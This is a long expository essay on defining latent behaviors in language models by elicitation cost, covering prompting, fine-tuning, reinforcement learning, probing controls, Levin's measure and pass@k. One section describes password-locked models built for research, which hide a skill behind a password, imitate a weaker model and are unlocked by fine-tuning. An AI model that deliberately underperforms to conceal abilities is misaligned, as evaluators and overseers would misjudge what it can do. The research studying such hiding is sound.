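# Defining latent behaviors by what it costs to elicit them from a pretrained model

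## What it means to ask whether a model already had a behavior

A latent behavior is one that a language model shows only after some intervention, such as a better prompt, a few worked examples, repeated tries or a small change to its weights. "Behavior" here means a specified pattern of output on a specified range of inputs. It covers both what a model can do, such as solving a class of equations, and what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests.

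Whenever a model does something new after developers train or prompt it, we can ask whether the behavior was already latent. The intervention may have brought out something the model could already reach, which researchers call elicitation, or supplied structure that the model lacked, which they call teaching. The difference matters in practice. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas they face a higher and more predictable barrier if the capability is absent.

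### Base models and the ways of changing their output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

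p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine these probabilities, so that the model better predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, and for most purposes one can treat it as a probability distribution over text. Pretraining does not aim to make the model answer questions. A base model given a question may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

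Changing the prompt is the lightest intervention. Opening a request with "You are a professional translator" shifts the probabilities of everything that follows without changing any of the model's weights.

In-context examples are a few inputs paired with good outputs, placed in the prompt before the new input. The model tends to continue the pattern. The examples stop having an effect once they are removed from the prompt.

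Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer collects demonstrations, which are inputs paired with good outputs, and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. The change persists across prompts.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need good outputs to start from, as long as there is a way to score what the model produces. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For language models, the objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

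### Loss as a number of bits

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token or label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is also the number of bits needed to encode that token or label with an ideal code built from the model's probabilities, which uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p.

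If a question has eight possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 1/8, the loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one item out of eight. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their losses add. The loss on a long answer is therefore the length of the message needed to send that answer to someone who has a copy of the same model. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give losses in nats; dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits.

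### Equal scores and unequal needs

Suppose models A and B each solve 2 percent of a set of arithmetic problems in an unusual notation when simply asked for the answers. After one demonstration, model A solves 80 percent, while model B needs several thousand demonstrations to reach that score. Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent capability and an absent one can start from identical scores, so comparing demonstrated performance cannot distinguish them.

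To explain how one example can have such a large effect, they point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several acceptable responses: "4", "a simple addition problem", "2 × 2". A model that learned arithmetic in pretraining may only need to be shown which kind of response the user wants, and one demonstration does that. A model that hasn't learned arithmetic would get little from the same demonstration beyond the answer to that one sum.

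Experimental evidence also supports this. Donoway and colleagues preview a test in which training on a skill ahead of time (multiplication, in one instance) cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This test is helpful because the experimenters taught the model the earlier skill themselves, so they did not have to guess what it had learned in pretraining. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, a few bits in a single example are often enough to elicit a large fraction of a model's best performance when the capability is latent. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

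So the phrase "already had it" refers to something that a score on a plain test doesn't measure, though it is harder to say exactly what that is.

### Two definitions that fail

A model can have a behavior that it doesn't show when asked. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For code generation, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many parameters, when the password is missing. An examiner without the password sees roughly the weak model's score.

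On tasks that require long written answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, this took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so it would certainly have been wrong to conclude from the plain request that the model lacked it.

These locks are artificial, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability hidden for some natural reason might be less salient in the model and harder to unlock. But milder failures occur without anyone planning them. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have brought out latent capabilities in many cases,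 sometimes long after a model's release.

One can try to rescue the definition by allowing better requests, as Greenblatt and colleagues do with two terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

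This definition is a clear improvement, but it leaves problems that its authors acknowledge. Showing that a model lacks a capability is difficult, since a prompt that nobody has found may still elicit it. The definition also excludes anything that fine-tuning could easily elicit. Finally, it needs a limit on which prompts count as "reasonable", somewhere between the one-line request and the dictionary. Those two prompts differ mainly in how much task-specific material they contain, so setting the limit carefully soon leads to counting tokens or bits.

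Under the opposite approach, a model has a behavior if it gives that behavior any probability above zero, regardless of how it responds to requests. The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this definition attractive. Under the objective that Li and Liu describe, the best new distribution multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Training can therefore raise the probability of any response except one that starts at zero, which stays there however large its reward. This makes zero look like a natural border between behaviors that training can amplify and those it would have to create.

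The trouble is that almost nothing lies on the far side of it. The last step of a language model is a softmax, which takes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary and gives token i the probability

exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the model gives every token a positive probability at every step. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so every finite sequence has nonzero probability, whether it is a correct proof or a page of noise.

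If a model has a behavior whenever it gives that behavior a nonzero probability, then even an untrained model has it. This definition puts the untrained model in the same class as a trained model that produces the behavior far more often. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and roughly uniform probabilities, a specified answer of 100 tokens has a code length of about 1,560 bits (100 × log₂ 50,000), which corresponds to about one success in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. For a trained model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.95, the same answer has a code length of 7.4 bits, or about one success in 170 attempts.

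Li and Liu conclude that strict mathematical support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, is too weak a notion for analyzing capabilities. They instead use "accessible support", the behaviors a model can produce in practice under finite budgets. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) raises the same objection. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A tester who sees no success in 1,000 independent samples can infer with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent, but cannot tell whether it is zero. Some samplers create true zeros by cutting off the least likely tokens, but then whether the model counts as having the behavior depends on a sampler setting.

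### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, by which they meant the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

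They tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMa model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The authors wrote another 200 and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared answers from the resulting model, LIMA, with those from other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to do better than Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

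The Alpaca comparison is probably the most informative of these, since only the later training differs. It suggests that the quantity of fine-tuning data mattered less than people had assumed, at least for producing answers that readers like. In further experiments on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the quality of the responses made a large difference, while adding more examples of the same kind made little.

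It is less clear how far this supports the hypothesis, because ties count toward the percentages above and a reader's preference between two answers only roughly indicates whether a model can solve hard problems. A forum critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects to the lack of benchmark tests. It calls the phrasing of the hypothesis "a bit vague" and argues against the more concrete prediction about small sets of examples.

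Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. This vagueness hurt the debate because later researchers supplied their own meanings. Some supporters of the hypothesis pointed to models that can perform a new task after training on a few examples, or after a change to a small share of their parameters. Others relied on prompting without changing the weights, as *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* does with in-context examples.

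Critics took the hypothesis to predict that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best score. They found that on many tasks the score kept improving with much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Both sets of findings can be correct, because a thousand examples may be enough for a good score on a task whose best score takes a million. The phrase "already had the capability" is ambiguous about which score is meant.

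### From a yes-or-no question to a price

Some more recent proposals replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of how much it takes to elicit a behavior from a given model at a given level of success. They count this in samples, prompt tokens, demonstrations, trained parameters, bits or units of compute. The measure describes how easily the permitted methods can elicit the behavior, but it doesn't show what the model knows or wants.

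By this measure, Models A and B score the same with no demonstrations but very differently with one. The password-locked coder fails the plain request, but a single demonstration is often enough to elicit its hidden skill. The untrained model gives the right answer a nonzero probability, but getting that answer would take 10⁴⁷⁰ samples, far more than anyone could draw.

The superficial alignment hypothesis also becomes easier to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues recast it as a claim about the length of the shortest program that adapts a pretrained model to a task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures elicitation by the number of parameters trained. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and recovering 95 percent took thousands to tens of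 thousands.

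## The form of a definition by cost

Definitions of latent behavior by cost share one form. A behavior B is latent in a model M, at success level δ, for a class I of interventions and within a budget b, if M doesn't show B at that level by default but some intervention in I that costs at most b makes it do so. The elicitation cost is the smallest budget that is enough:

cost(B, δ, I; M) = min { c(i) : i is in I, and M with i scores at least δ on B }

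Here c(i) is the amount of some resource that the intervention i uses, such as tokens, demonstrations or bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use one version of this form. They call a model "(b, δ)-adaptable" to a task if some program of at most b bits, given the model's weights, scores at least δ on that task.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The definition of a behavior must state the range of inputs it covers. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of asking whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself. People find this question very hard for large numbers in general but very easy for large numbers that end in 0. Since 432,150 belongs to both groups, a right answer doesn't show which group the person can handle. Using a single known question also causes a problem for elicitation,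 because the intervention can contain the answer.

The description of the model has to say what doesn't count toward the program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as part of the model, and software libraries as part of the machine that runs the program, so neither adds to the length. They admit that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole solution in a library. The version of the model also matters, because an assistant and the base model behind it can require programs of very different lengths for the same behavior.

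Without a fixed success level, every comparison produces a winner, even when all the candidates are bad. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, find this fault in the usual ways of scoring representations, the vectors a network computes from its input. They instead choose a tolerable loss ε first and then count the labeled examples a classifier needs before its loss falls below ε, which is an elicitation cost measured in demonstrations.

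Whether a behavior counts as latent can depend on the class of interventions allowed, even when the model stays the same. The password-locked coder's skill is latent if the class includes fine-tuning, but not if it includes only ordinary requests. The definition must therefore specify the class before the cost can be measured. Costs from different classes also come in different units, and there is no obvious way to compare ten prompt tokens with ten trained parameters.

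Leaving out the budget does the most damage, because then everything is latent.

### Why a curve is better than a point

Even a definition with all five parts can mislead if it uses a single budget and a single success level. Whitney and colleagues show this with a small example. Each input is a string of d bits, and a secret string s has the same length. The label is 1 if the number of positions where both the input and s have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. One representation of the input is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw input.

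Suppose d = 100 and α = 10 percent. Someone who trusts the noisy copy scores 90 percent without any training examples, and will never do better. A learner using the raw input does little better than chance at first, but each example gives a linear equation in s, so after 100 independent examples the learner can solve for s and score 100 percent. The noisy copy therefore looks like the better representation with 20 examples, and the raw input does with 200. Reaching 85 percent takes fewer examples with the noisy copy, but reaching 95 percent is possible only with the raw input.

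A cost curve plots the best success level at each budget, so one can read off the success level for a given budget or the cost of a given success level. The cost can't fall as the success level rises, since any intervention that reaches 90 percent has also reached 80. Otherwise the curve can have almost any shape, and the curves of two models can cross. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report curves because they see no principled way to pick one pair of budget and success level as the criterion for a "superficial" change.

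### The triviality objection

The most serious objection to defining latent behaviors by cost is that the definition might include everything. The argument runs as follows:

1. A behavior is a pattern of output on a range of inputs, so (leaving aside uncomputable patterns) some program or table produces it.
2. An intervention can carry that program or table into the model. A prompt can include a dictionary, and fine-tuning can overwrite every weight.
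3. With a large enough budget, the definition permits such an intervention.
4. A behavior is latent if some permitted intervention brings it out.

Every behavior is therefore latent in every model large enough to implement it, even one with random weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a formal counterpart of the second premise. A program that receives a model's weights need not use them, so the shortest program that produces a behavior with the model is never longer than the shortest one without it.

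Research on the inner workings of networks has run into the same problem. In that field, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing one has the matching effect on the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network maps onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise states that without limits on the translation, "every neural network implements every algorithm." Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights, for the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly, although the models had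 learned no English.

In experiments on trained models, Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. So the map's complexity was informative about the network, but its mere existence was not. This suggests a way to fix the definition by cost.

We can reject the third premise because a stated budget rules out very large interventions, but I think this is not quite enough.

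Some behaviors are so simple that any useful budget is enough to elicit them. A few training examples will make almost any model, even one with random weights, answer "yes" to everything, so a fixed budget would count that behavior as latent in all of these models.

### Comparing with the baseline cost

The better reply is to ask what the same success level would cost without the pretrained model:

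saving = baseline cost − elicitation cost

The saving is the cost of producing a behavior without the pretrained model minus the cost of producing it with the model. It is close to zero if the intervention supplies everything the behavior requires, and large if the model already supplies most of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as this difference, with both costs measured as program lengths.

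The success level also matters. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a best score of 26.6 percent from a 7-billion-parameter model with random weights, against 68.5 percent from the pretrained version. Getting a pretrained model to 25 percent is therefore weak evidence that pretraining supplied anything, while getting it to 60 percent is much stronger evidence.

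Aaronson uses the same kind of comparison against an argument about waterfalls, versions of which he finds in the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. The laws of physics carry each of n possible starting states of a waterfall to a different final state. If we number the starting states from 1 to n, then for any rule that rearranges these numbers, we can label the final states so that the waterfall appears to follow the rule. Since the rule could encode good chess moves, the waterfall "plays chess" under a suitable labeling, and whether something computes seems to depend only on how an observer labels its states.

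Aaronson responds by imagining that we use the waterfall to choose a chess move. We would need one efficient procedure to turn a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another to read a good move from the final state. He argues that such a procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs similar time and memory. He doesn't prove this, but it suggests a test of the waterfall's contribution, which is to remove it and see whether playing chess then takes more time or memory. The equivalent test for a language model is to remove the pretrained weights.

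Complexity theorists have met a version of this difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. They usually call a problem hardest if a program with very little working memory could solve all the others with its help. The memory limit is needed because a program allowed polynomial time could solve the others with no help, so every problem would qualify. Aaronson concludes that an equivalence between two computations is informative only if the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem.

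A second defense against triviality is to restrict the interventions in advance. A limit of twenty prompt tokens, for example, keeps the French–English dictionary out of the prompt. The restriction also has to cover how the task is presented because, as Aaronson points out, factoring whole numbers is trivial if each number is given as a product of primes. These restrictions are easier to apply than a baseline comparison, but they can exclude interventions that would have shown something real about the model.

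### Controls for probing classifiers

Researchers who use probes have debated baselines for years, using measurements. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's representations. If the probe is accurate, the representations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. This is the triviality objection, with the probe as the intervention.

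Their answer was the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Pretraining can't have taught a model these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, Hewitt and Liang obtained these results:

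| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns an arbitrary table nearly as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

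Two papers question this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that random tags make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, and the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control gave the wrong answer. A probe that prompted the model scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the model's representations may help even when the labels are random. If so, a random-label baseline will understate what the model contributes.

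Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the measure instead of the probe. They imagine that Alice wants to send a list of labels to Bob, who already has the inputs. She sends a first block of labels with a code that treats every label as equally likely. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the list. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block and pᵢ as the probe's probability for label yᵢ when Alice sends it, the total is

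t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the later labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short total, and a probe that needs many gives a long one. Voita and Titov call this extra length the "amount of effort" behind a score.

Their clearest result concerns ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. Sending the real tags took about 173,000 bits, compared with about 302,000 for random tags, even though probes on that layer were more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). Across ten probe designs, the code was always shorter for the real tags, while accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight.

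Voita and Titov also used the other baseline, a model without its training. They replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random matrices and repeated the tagging test on a larger dataset. Accuracy on the first layer above it fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but the code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. Accuracy measured after a great deal of probe training shows little of the difference, because by then both probes have had enough data to score well.

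Whitney and colleagues point out that the description length adds up the losses over a dataset of a chosen size, so the ranking of two representations can still change as the dataset grows. The total also grows without limit if the inputs don't fully determine the labels. Controls have not become routine either. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies directions in a model's internal activity, describes them as "a discipline this subfield lacks".

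### The size of an intervention and the cost of finding it

So far the cost c(i) has been the size of the intervention, but finding the intervention can take far more or far less effort than its size suggests. Suppose someone locks a model with a random password of eight characters, each drawn from a set of 32. Each character carries 5 bits, so supplying the password is an intervention of only 40 bits. A person who doesn't know the password, and who learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it is wrong, faces 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹². Trying them all at a thousand guesses a second would take about 35 years.

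The number of guesses needed depends on what the guesser learns from each guess. If the model did slightly better for each correct character, the guesser could find the characters one at a time, and 8 × 32 = 256 guesses would be enough, even though the password would still be 40 bits long. Cryptographic results allow for short triggers that no efficient search can find.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, often makes a change that is long to write out but easy to find. New 16-bit values for every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model take up about 48 billion bits, but an ordinary training run finds them without guessing, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight. If cost were measured by size alone, this intervention would cost more than a billion times as much as the password.

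Which cost matters depends on who is eliciting the behavior. Someone who has already found the password can share it in a short message, and the recipients don't have to search for it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. That is reasonable for measuring how much information a model lacks, but it can make a behavior look easy to elicit when nobody could find the program that elicits it.

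### Levin's measure

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a way to charge for both. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In the binary form that Marcus Hutter gives in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the measure for an output x is

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : program p outputs x }

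The logarithm comes from a method of searching through all programs at once. The method gives each program p a share of 2^(−length(p)) of the computing time, so short programs get more. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after about t × 2^(length(p)) steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that number is length(p) + log₂ t, the quantity in Levin's formula. Levin states that for any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, searching in order of increasing Kt is as fast as any algorithm, up to a constant factor.

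By Levin's measure, a program that contains the 40-bit password costs about as much as one that searches for it. A short answer from a 7-billion-parameter model takes on the order of 10¹² arithmetic operations, or about 2⁴⁰. A program that contains the password and queries the model once is 40 bits long, plus some fixed code, and runs for about 2⁴⁰ operations, so it costs about 80 bits. A program that tries every possible password until one works needs only the fixed code but runs for 2⁴⁰ × 2⁴⁰ operations, so it also costs about 80 bits.

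Length alone doesn't have this property. For a password of a million bits, a program that tries every possible password is far shorter than the password itself, so under a measure that ignores running time the behavior would count as easy to elicit, even though the search could never finish. Levin's measure also gives more sensible results for fine-tuning. One doesn't have to write out 48 billion bits of weights if a short training script and its data can reproduce them, and a run of 10¹⁸ operations adds only about 60 bits to the length of the script and data.

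A thousandfold increase in computing time adds just 10 bits to Kt, which understates the difference for anyone who has to pay for the computers. The constant factors are also enormous. Hutter remarks in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the factor of 2 to the power of the program's length limits the use of this kind of search. Kt is probably best used as a check on measures of size, with the size of an intervention and the computation needed to find it reported separately where both are known.

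### Why measured costs are upper bounds

A researcher can show that an elicitation cost is at most b by finding one intervention that costs b or less and reaches the success level on fresh inputs. To show that the cost is higher than b, the researcher must establish that every permitted intervention within that budget fails, so a failed search leaves open whether the cost is higher.

Trying every program is rarely possible, since there are more than 10¹² programs of 40 bits and about 10¹²⁰⁴ of 4,000 bits. Programs with no time limit add a more basic difficulty, because some never stop and no general method can tell which. Levin's paper relies on the fact that a computer can list all the true upper bounds on a string's complexity by running programs and recording their outputs. A computer can't list all the true lower bounds, because that would make the complexity computable. Vergara-Browne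 and colleagues prove that their measure has the same problem, so they present their curves as upper bounds that a shorter, undiscovered program might lower.

There are exceptions. A tester can exhaust a small class, such as all single-token prompts. Someone who drew a 40-bit password at random knows that a million blind guesses have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. But that estimate applies only to guessing the password, and fine-tuning might still get around the lock.

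Baseline costs are also upper bounds, so the saving is harder to measure than either cost. It will look too large if researchers find a good intervention for the pretrained model but miss the lowest-cost way to train the behavior from scratch, and too small if they make the opposite mistake. For this reason, Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't estimate the saving directly. They state the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of the cost with the model, for tasks that are presumably complex without it.

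A failed search can still be evidence, depending on how good the search was. If the same methods reliably elicit behaviors that researchers have deliberately hidden, as in password-locked models, their failure elsewhere is stronger evidence than the failure of a few hand-written prompts.

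## Cost in samples, prompts and in-context examples

The lightest interventions do not change the model's weights. A user can draw more samples, write a different prompt, or put worked examples before the new input.

### Repeated sampling

Suppose each response shows a behavior with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k responses shows it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

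When p = 10⁻⁴, a 95 percent chance of at least one success requires about 30,000 samples. The code length for this value of p is −log₂ 10⁻⁴, or 13.3 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of samples needed. A behavior at 20 bits takes about 3 million samples and one at 40 bits about 3 trillion, so sampling soon becomes impractical.

The formula also assumes someone can recognize a success. Unit tests can do this for a program. But a patient who gets 30,000 answers to a medical question can't use them without a way to tell which is right, so the effort of checking should count too.

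Researchers usually average pass@k over a set of problems, and the average depends on how a model's successes are spread across those problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models. Model A has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on any try, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 percent with one try, but with ten tries A scores 99.9 percent and B still scores 50.

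### Accessible support

Li and Liu picture a model's accessible support as a landscape. Behaviors in a *basin* appear under ordinary sampling. Behaviors in a *tail* rarely appear in a single try but do appear over many tries. Behaviors behind a *barrier* require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or using several tools.

A tail behavior and a barrier behavior can have the same overall probability, but checking partial work makes the barrier behavior easier to find. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it takes about 30 billion samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the whole solution. With a checker that confirms each step, the search needs only about 100 short tries on average. The elicitation cost therefore depends heavily on whether the permitted interventions include checking partial work.

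From this picture Li and Liu derive four regimes of post-training:

- In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the behavior already lies in a basin and the training data show it clearly. Training makes it more consistent. They place much of format control and instruction following here.
- *Tail reweighting* makes a rare behavior common. Benchmark scores can jump, which makes this easy to mistake for a new capability. The evidence to look for is whether the base model already succeeds with a larger sampling budget.
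- *Barrier-crossing discovery* changes how the model generates its attempts, for example through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools.
- In *unsupported regimes*, the base model gives the behavior no probability, and training has nothing to amplify until new information comes in from outside.

Since the softmax never outputs zero, a behavior is "unsupported" in practice when its probability is too small for it to be sampled within the available budget. A behavior with p = 10⁻⁴ is unlikely to appear in 100 samples but very likely to appear in 100,000. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic concept without a unique estimator, and they define its regions relative to a particular base model, decoding policy, evaluation signal and compute budget.

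Their exp(R/β) formula for training with a KL penalty shows what tail reweighting takes. If p is the base distribution and q the best new one, the rescaling cancels when we compare a rare response a with a common response b:

ln [q(a) / q(b)] = ln [p(a) / p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

The rare response overtakes the common one when the left side rises above zero, which requires

R(a) − R(b) > β × ln [p(b) / p(a)]

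If the base odds are 1 to 10⁴, the logarithm is 9.2 nats (the 13.3 bits from the sampling example), so the reward gap has to exceed 9.2β. Suppose the rare answer is correct and earns 1, while the common answer is wrong and earns 0. With β = 0.1, the gap is just large enough, and the rare answer ends up about twice as likely as the common one. With β = 0.05, it ends up nearly 50,000 times as likely. A small change in the penalty can therefore make it look as if the model has suddenly gained a new ability.

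But the formula describes the optimum, which training may never reach. A reward can't amplify a response that the model doesn't produce during training.

### Base models at large k

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. RLVR has greatly raised scores in mathematics and coding. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models solve any problems that their base models can't solve with repeated sampling.

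They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. To estimate pass@k with little noise, they drew n responses per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The trained models won at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

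Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, and tested it as training went on. These are the percentages of problems solved on held-out problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
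| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The gains at one try are much larger than the changes at 256 tries, so this training mostly reduced the number of samples needed to get a correct answer. The drop in performance at 256 tries is clearest late in training. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500.

The base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a range of coding problems from LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

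This makes sense because training draws few responses to each problem. With 128 problems per step, 8 responses per problem and a training set of 2,000 problems, 450 steps draw about 230 responses to each one. If a correct answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and nothing else raises it, the chance of drawing one at any point in training is about 2 percent. Yue and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from these runs, so the obstacle was finding the rare answers rather than meeting the 9.2β condition.

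They concluded that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They contrasted this with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model on pass@k at every k tested.

### Lucky guesses

A wrong chain of reasoning sometimes ends in the right number, and with enough tries this becomes likely. Dragoi and colleagues give a case from the OMEGA benchmark where the test answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem within 8,192 tries, but it could have done so without reasoning, since picking one of the 30 values at random has a 98.7 percent chance of hitting the right one within 128 tries.

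Dragoi and colleagues propose a different score, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its responses. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks that differ from the training data, the base model scored 14.9 percent at τ = 0.2 and 1.1 percent at τ = 0.8. GRPO raised these scores to 22.7 and 12.0 percent. But a minimum success rate of 0.2 corresponds roughly to a budget of five samples, so these results show that training helps at small budgets, not whether it helps at large ones. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with more of the weight near zero as k grows.

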